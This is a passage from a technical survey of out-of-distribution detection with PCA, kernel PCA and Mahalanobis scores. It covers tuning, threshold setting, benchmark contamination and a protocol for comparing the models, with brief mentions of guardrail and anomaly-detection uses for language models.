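Training the same architecture differently can change how detectors rank. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, no detector was best for all 56 networks. Methods that alter the features are also sensitive to the network and its training. ReAct, which caps large feature values, helped on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 in earlier experiments, but in this benchmark it improved the energy score in only 33% of the VGG-13 tests and 21% of the ResNet-18 tests.

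### Contrastive and self-supervised training

Networks trained without class labels do not necessarily form the compact class clusters that many detectors rely on. *ReMaD* (2026) makes this point about the Mahalanobis distance, whose assumption of clusters comes from work on trained classifiers. The paper proposes changes that require little computation and adapt the distance to large pretrained models without fine-tuning them.

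Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested two such models by training only a linear classifier on top of their fixed features. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and CLIP from images with captions. Self-duality ranged from 0.61 to 1.29, similar to the fine-tuned ViTs, but the leading detectors were not the same:

| Model | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | NECO and ViM led | Not listed separately | Normalised Mahalanobis, for three of four ID datasets |
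| CLIP | fDBD, for all four ID datasets | NCI for three, ViM for two | Plain residual for two; kernel PCA, NCI and fDBD also appeared |

Most of the subspace methods in this table are flat. A few directions accounted for between 32% and 81% of the variation within classes, so a flat model with few directions could describe much of it. Across both models, the normalised Mahalanobis distance was the best single choice for far OOD data, with an average gap of 0.85. The shortlist from collapse had a gap of 8.08 on far OOD data because it rarely included that distance.

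Ding and colleagues also found mixed results, with the linear model ahead on DINO and the nonlinear models slightly ahead on DINOv2. Pretraining without labels is therefore not by itself a reason to choose a nonlinear model.

Supervised contrastive training uses labels, and Fang and colleagues found that the Gaussian kernel helped much less after it than after standard training. This is probably because supervised contrastive training groups each class's features more tightly, which leaves less for a nonlinear model to correct.

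### Hidden states of language models

The same scores can flag unfamiliar text, but a language model produces a separate feature vector, or hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word). A detector first has to combine these vectors. The usual method is to average them:

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a standard detector of this kind, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2023. It fits one Gaussian to the averages from the training texts and scores a new text by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean.

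*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the idea to a guardrail, a model that classifies inputs to an AI system as safe or unsafe. The detector averages each input's token vectors from the guardrail's second-to-last layer, then computes one mean for safe inputs, one for unsafe inputs and a shared covariance matrix. It flags a new input as OOD if the input is too far from both means. The guardrail's answer is then less trustworthy because the input resembles neither the safe nor the unsafe training examples.

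Researchers have also applied nonlinear models to language-model features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fits several detectors to the features that a trusted set of inputs produces at each layer. They include the Mahalanobis distance over all directions, a version limited to the top principal components, and two nonlinear methods (a normalising flow and the local outlier factor). The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a new point with the density around its neighbours. The version limited to the top components measures distance only inside the subspace, so it misses inputs that are unusual only in the residual.

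These designs give little evidence about whether language-model features need a curved model. How a detector combines the tokens may matter more. Suppose each token vector has a single entry, and a familiar text has the values 1 and −1 while an unfamiliar one has 5 and −5. Both average to zero, so any detector that uses only the average, flat or curved, gives them the same score. *AP-OOD* illustrates this failure with a similar example. It splits the Mahalanobis distance into separate directions and replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which can weight some tokens more than others. The detector can learn this pooling from ID text alone, or use examples of unfamiliar text when they are available.

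## Tuning, setting the threshold and testing the detector

After choosing a suitable network and layer, the user must still choose the detector's settings. For every subspace model, these include the fraction of variance to keep. Kernel PCA also requires a kernel width and, in its fast form, a number of random features. Pooling matters too, because it determines the length of the feature vectors.

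### Choosing the settings

| Setting | Too low | Too high | What ID data can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance kept | Ordinary ID variation enters the residual | OOD differences disappear into the subspace | A rough range |
| Kernel parameter $\gamma$ | Kernel PCA behaves like linear PCA | All new inputs look equally far away | Both extremes |
| Number of random features $M$ | Scores change with each random draw | Extra computation | A sufficient value |
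| Grid positions kept after pooling | The detector loses spatial information | Vectors are too long for the number of samples | Whether there are enough samples |

Held-out ID images can rule out the worst values of $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is far too high, their errors all lie near the maximum, while training images have much smaller errors. If it is far too low, kernel PCA ranks them almost exactly as linear PCA does. The number of random features, $M$, is the easiest to set. One can fit the detector with several random draws and raise $M$ until each image's score stops changing. Fang and colleagues found that detection improved as $M$ grew. To limit computation, they set $M$ to four times the length of the feature vector on CIFAR-10 and twice the length on ImageNet-1K.

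Between the extremes, ID data give little guidance because they contain no examples of what the detector should flag. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used AUGRC as the target when they tuned their detectors on ID images alone. Without OOD images, the only failures included in this metric are familiar images that the network misclassifies. A setting that detects those mistakes well may not be the best one for detecting OOD inputs.

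Tuning on a separate OOD collection, such as the Tiny ImageNet pictures that Ndiour and colleagues used, gives more direct guidance. This method is sound if the tuning images differ from the test images in both source and processing. If the same software shrank both collections, for example, the detector could be tuned to the resulting artefacts. Settings chosen with one tuning set may also work badly for other OOD inputs, just as the best layer for SVHN was not the best for LSUN.

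Tuning on the test OOD sets makes results look better than they are. Fang and colleagues computed their sensitivity curves on the benchmark's own OOD sets. The curves show which settings matter, but the best score on a curve is not a sound estimate of performance on new data. Each curve varies one setting and holds the others fixed, so the curves don't show whether the best share of variance depends on the kernel width.

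Tuning on the test sets favours the model with more settings to try. Suppose that PCA is tuned over five shares of variance, and kernel PCA over the same five shares combined with four kernel widths, which makes 20 settings. If every setting has a true AUROC of 90%, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best measured AUROC will average 91.2% for PCA and 91.9% for kernel PCA. Kernel PCA would then appear 0.7 points better even though the two models were equally good. Neighbouring settings tend to have similar errors, which reduces this effect, but tuning on the test sets also selects settings that suit those particular images.

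The results of a detector that uses random features also depend on which random vectors it draws, so a difference of a point or less between two such detectors may be due to chance. Fang and colleagues published no error bars, on the grounds that their networks were already trained and PCA is deterministic. That reasoning holds for PCA on normalised vectors, but not for the version with random features.

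Tuning can also fit a detector too closely to one benchmark. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) cites medical and industrial benchmarks on which many detectors performed very differently than in the settings they were developed for. It proposes a subspace detector that combines several layers and needs neither OOD data for calibration nor separate tuning for each benchmark.

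### How many samples a fit needs

A covariance estimate becomes unreliable when the number of dimensions approaches the number of samples. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, drew training and test samples from the same Gaussian distribution and fitted a mean and covariance to the training samples. The test samples lay farther from the fitted model than the training samples did, and this gap grew with the number of dimensions and shrank with more data.

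For Gaussian data, the effect has a simple formula. With $n$ training samples in $d$ dimensions, the training samples have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of exactly $d$. For new samples from the same distribution, the average is approximately

$$\frac{n}{n-d}\, d$$

The next table applies this to 2,000 dimensions, close to the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. Its last column gives the approximate share of new ID inputs that a detector would flag if its threshold accepted 95% of the training samples.

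| Training samples | Average squared distance, training | Average squared distance, new ID | New ID inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,330 | Nearly 100% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,220 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,080 | 39% |

Even with 25 samples per dimension, the false-alarm rate would be almost eight times the intended 5%.

Having too few samples lowers AUROC much less. Maciejewski and colleagues also created OOD samples by shifting the mean by 8 units, and reported that a statistic for their separation from ID test data rose from 39 with 5,000 samples to 154 with 50,000. But this statistic grows with the number of test samples, which also increased tenfold. Without that effect, the separation rose only from 0.78 to 0.97 standard deviations, which corresponds to a rise in AUROC from 71% to 75%. Even an exact covariance matrix would give only 76%, because a shift this small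 is hard to detect in 2,000 dimensions however much data there is. Their conclusion that estimation error makes near-OOD samples indistinguishable therefore seems too strong.

The same distinction helps explain why Ndiour and colleagues could cut their training data to a fifth and usually lose less than a point of AUROC. A small sample inflates the errors of both new ID inputs and OOD inputs, so their ranking changes little. The PCA residual also avoids dividing by small variances. Their result doesn't show whether a threshold set on the training images would still work.

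### Setting the threshold on new images

Errors on the training images are too small to use for setting the threshold, because PCA fits the subspace to minimize the error on those same images. For example, with 60 training images and 59 kept directions, every training image has an error of zero. A threshold of zero would then flag almost any new image, including ordinary ones.

The network has adapted to its training images as well. Maciejewski and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, training images were closer to their class means than test images were, even in Euclidean distance, which requires no covariance estimate. Their statistic for this gap was 8.9 with Euclidean distance and 8.8 with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, but 40.1 with a separate matrix for each class.

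The images used to set the threshold must be new to both the network and the detector. If the scores of $m$ such images are sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold for accepting 95% of in-distribution inputs is the score at position $0.95(m+1)$, rounded up. With 999 images, this is the 950th score. The actual false-alarm rate depends on which images are in the sample. Its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 images, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. If the camera or the setting changes later, the threshold must be set again with new images.

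### How many alarms are right

Most alarms can be false even when the detector works as intended. Suppose that it checks 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. There are 9,900 ID inputs, and 5% of them produce 495 false alarms. FPR95 determines how many of the 100 OOD inputs the detector catches. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, the share of alarms that are right is

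$$\frac{\pi\,(1 - \text{FPR95})}{\pi\,(1 - \text{FPR95}) + 0.05\,(1 - \pi)}$$

The table uses the average results of Fang and colleagues for the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50.

| Detector | FPR95 | OOD inputs caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA after length normalisation | 58.4% | 42 of 100 | 8% |
| Kernel PCA | 48.6% | 51 of 100 | 9% |
| PCA with ReAct | 18.7% | 81 of 100 | 14% |
| Kernel PCA with ReAct | 17.7% | 82 of 100 | 14% |
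| A perfect detector at the same threshold | 0% | 100 of 100 | 17% |

By itself, kernel PCA detects nine or ten more OOD inputs than normalised PCA. When both are combined with ReAct, kernel PCA detects one more in every 10,000 inputs.

No detector can get more than 17% of its alarms right in this example, because the threshold sets the number of false alarms at 495. If 10% of inputs were OOD, 53% of kernel PCA's alarms would be right, or 65% with ReAct. When OOD inputs are rare, the threshold has to be stricter, and FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs a detector catches there. Someone who can tolerate only 50 false alarms in 10,000 inputs should measure detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

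### Signs of trouble

| Sign | Possible cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC below 50% | OOD vectors are shorter than ID vectors, or the "OOD" class was in the training data | Compare vector lengths, and search the training data for the class |
| Good results on Textures only | Short vectors on the other sets, or a detector that exploits one narrow theme | Normalise length, and test on more varied images |
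| Large changes with pooling | Too few samples for long vectors, or useful information in the positions | Fit with more data, or keep fewer directions |
| A gain from kernel PCA that disappears when PCA also uses normalised vectors | The gain came from removing length differences | Use the flat model |
| Held-out ID errors far above training errors | Too many directions, too narrow a kernel or too little data | Refit, and set the threshold on held-out images |

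An AUROC below 50% can indicate a fault in the test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 32.6% on a collection of scanned documents with memos as the OOD class. The network had learned to recognise memos, and the detector's ID data included them, so the detector correctly treated them as ID. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

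Balachandran proposes a way to test whether a supposedly OOD class leaked into a network's training data, without retraining the network. A linear classifier is trained on labelled features to separate the supposed OOD class from the ID data. If it succeeds almost perfectly while every ordinary detector has an AUROC below 65%, the network was probably trained on that class. In controlled trials, the test found 18 of 20 leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which Balachandran considers clean but hard. Leaks are therefore mainly a risk for people who make an OOD set by setting aside some of their own classes.

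### Familiar objects in OOD test sets

The usual OOD sets for ImageNet-1K have the opposite fault, because many of their images contain objects from ImageNet-1K classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several sets and counted an image as ID if any such object was visible, even in the background. Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Other overlaps were incidental, such as zebras in the "striped" category of Textures.

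A detector that treated these images like other ID images would accept 95% of them, which sets a lower limit on its FPR95. The table compares this limit with Fang and colleagues' results for kernel PCA with ReAct.

| OOD set | Images with ID objects | Lower limit on FPR95 | Kernel PCA with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 12.6% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 28.7% |

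On Textures and Places, the measured FPR95 is far below the limit, so the detector must have rejected roughly half or more of the images with familiar objects. That may be acceptable when the object is a small detail in an unfamiliar scene, but a detector then achieves a low FPR95 on these sets partly by rejecting objects the classifier can recognise. A better classifier can therefore score worse. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside a desert road, which counted as an error, while a weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and its low confidence counted as correct.

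Removing images that contain ID objects from Places improved the vision transformer's FPR95 by 26.3% with the Mahalanobis distance and 19.6% with softmax, so contamination can also hide differences between detectors. In SSB-hard, a near-OOD set used in several experiments described earlier, 41.6% of the images contained ID objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They chose difficult classes that don't represent the OOD inputs of any particular application, so they recommend reporting results for each class as well as the average. Their best detector, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network tended to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels. *Revisiting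 Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger alternative, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 manually curated images in 637 classes.

They also supply 17 kinds of simple artificial image, such as plain black, each used as a separate test. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM and the Mahalanobis distance each failed several of these tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt, both accepted every black, white and grey image, while a score based on cosine similarity rejected them all. Both may have accepted these images because their feature vectors are short, since cosine similarity ignores length. The tests take little effort to run, and a blocked or broken camera could easily produce such images.

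### Unusual features and unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which applies even when the test sets are clean. They argue that feature-based detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from another distribution. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and those may be useless for recognising anything else. They trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

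Li and colleagues looked for the same problem in four ImageNet-1K networks by training a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features. It couldn't fully separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD, and the error was still above 5% with a very large DINOv2 model. This error is a limit only for linear separation, although Li and colleagues treat it as a limit for every feature-based method. For example, no straight line separates the points on a circle from its centre, but a classifier with a quadratic kernel can. A detector with a curved boundary could in principle do better, but they did not test one.

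A detector may also fail to use information that the features contain. When Li and colleagues used OOD data to choose the best principal directions for the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But on a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so relying on a single OOD set for tuning is risky.

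A closer fit to the ID data doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID and OOD data come from normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact ID distribution scores each point by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the ID data very poorly, but points further to the right then always get higher scores, and AUROC rises to 92.1%. They found a similar conflict between fit and detection in ResNet-50 features, where detection improved steadily as they replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix. A curved subspace that describes ID features more accurately than a flat one may therefore be no better at detecting OOD inputs.

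Balachandran calls his findings complementary to this objection. He found that some dramatic failures come from badly built tests and disappear when the test is corrected. But in 19 clean settings, no detector without labels matched a classifier with OOD labels, which reached an AUROC between 87% and 100%. The signals in that comparison came from disturbing the network and measuring its response, so the result supports the objection but doesn't directly test a subspace model.

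The objection is stronger against the claim that a detector can recognise any unfamiliar input than against using one for kinds of input on which it has passed a test. Li and colleagues accept that current methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and that pretraining on many classes generally helps. The most natural remedy they discuss, an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, has a similar weakness. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice. Training on examples of OOD inputs makes sense for someone who knows which ones to expect. Otherwise, a subspace detector remains a reasonable choice, but its test results apply only to inputs like those in the test.

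### A protocol for comparing the models

The following steps compare plain PCA, PCA on length-normalised vectors and kernel PCA on equal terms:

1. Choose the network, layer and pooling first, and extract every feature vector once so that all three models use the same data.
2. Fit the models to the network's training images. Keep two further groups of ID images that the network has never seen, one for the threshold and one for the final test.
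3. Choose one OOD collection for tuning and several others for testing. Check that none contains ID classes. For ImageNet-1K, include NINCO or ImageNet-OOD.
4. Give each model the same number of trial settings. Fit kernel PCA to the same normalised vectors as the second PCA model. If it uses landmarks, choose them at random, not by the classifier's confidence.
5. Set each threshold on the first group of held-out ID images, and measure the actual false-alarm rate on the second.
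6. Run the tuned detectors on the test sets once. Report AUROC and FPR95 for every OOD set, along with the results on plain black, white and grey images.
7. Repeat the comparison with new random features or landmarks and, if possible, with several separately trained networks. Report how much the differences between the models vary.

The difference in detection results between plain and normalised PCA measures the effect of feature length, and the difference between normalised PCA and kernel PCA measures what the curved model adds. Kernel PCA justifies its extra computation only if it improves detection by more than the variation between repeats, and does so on the kinds of OOD input that matter for the application.
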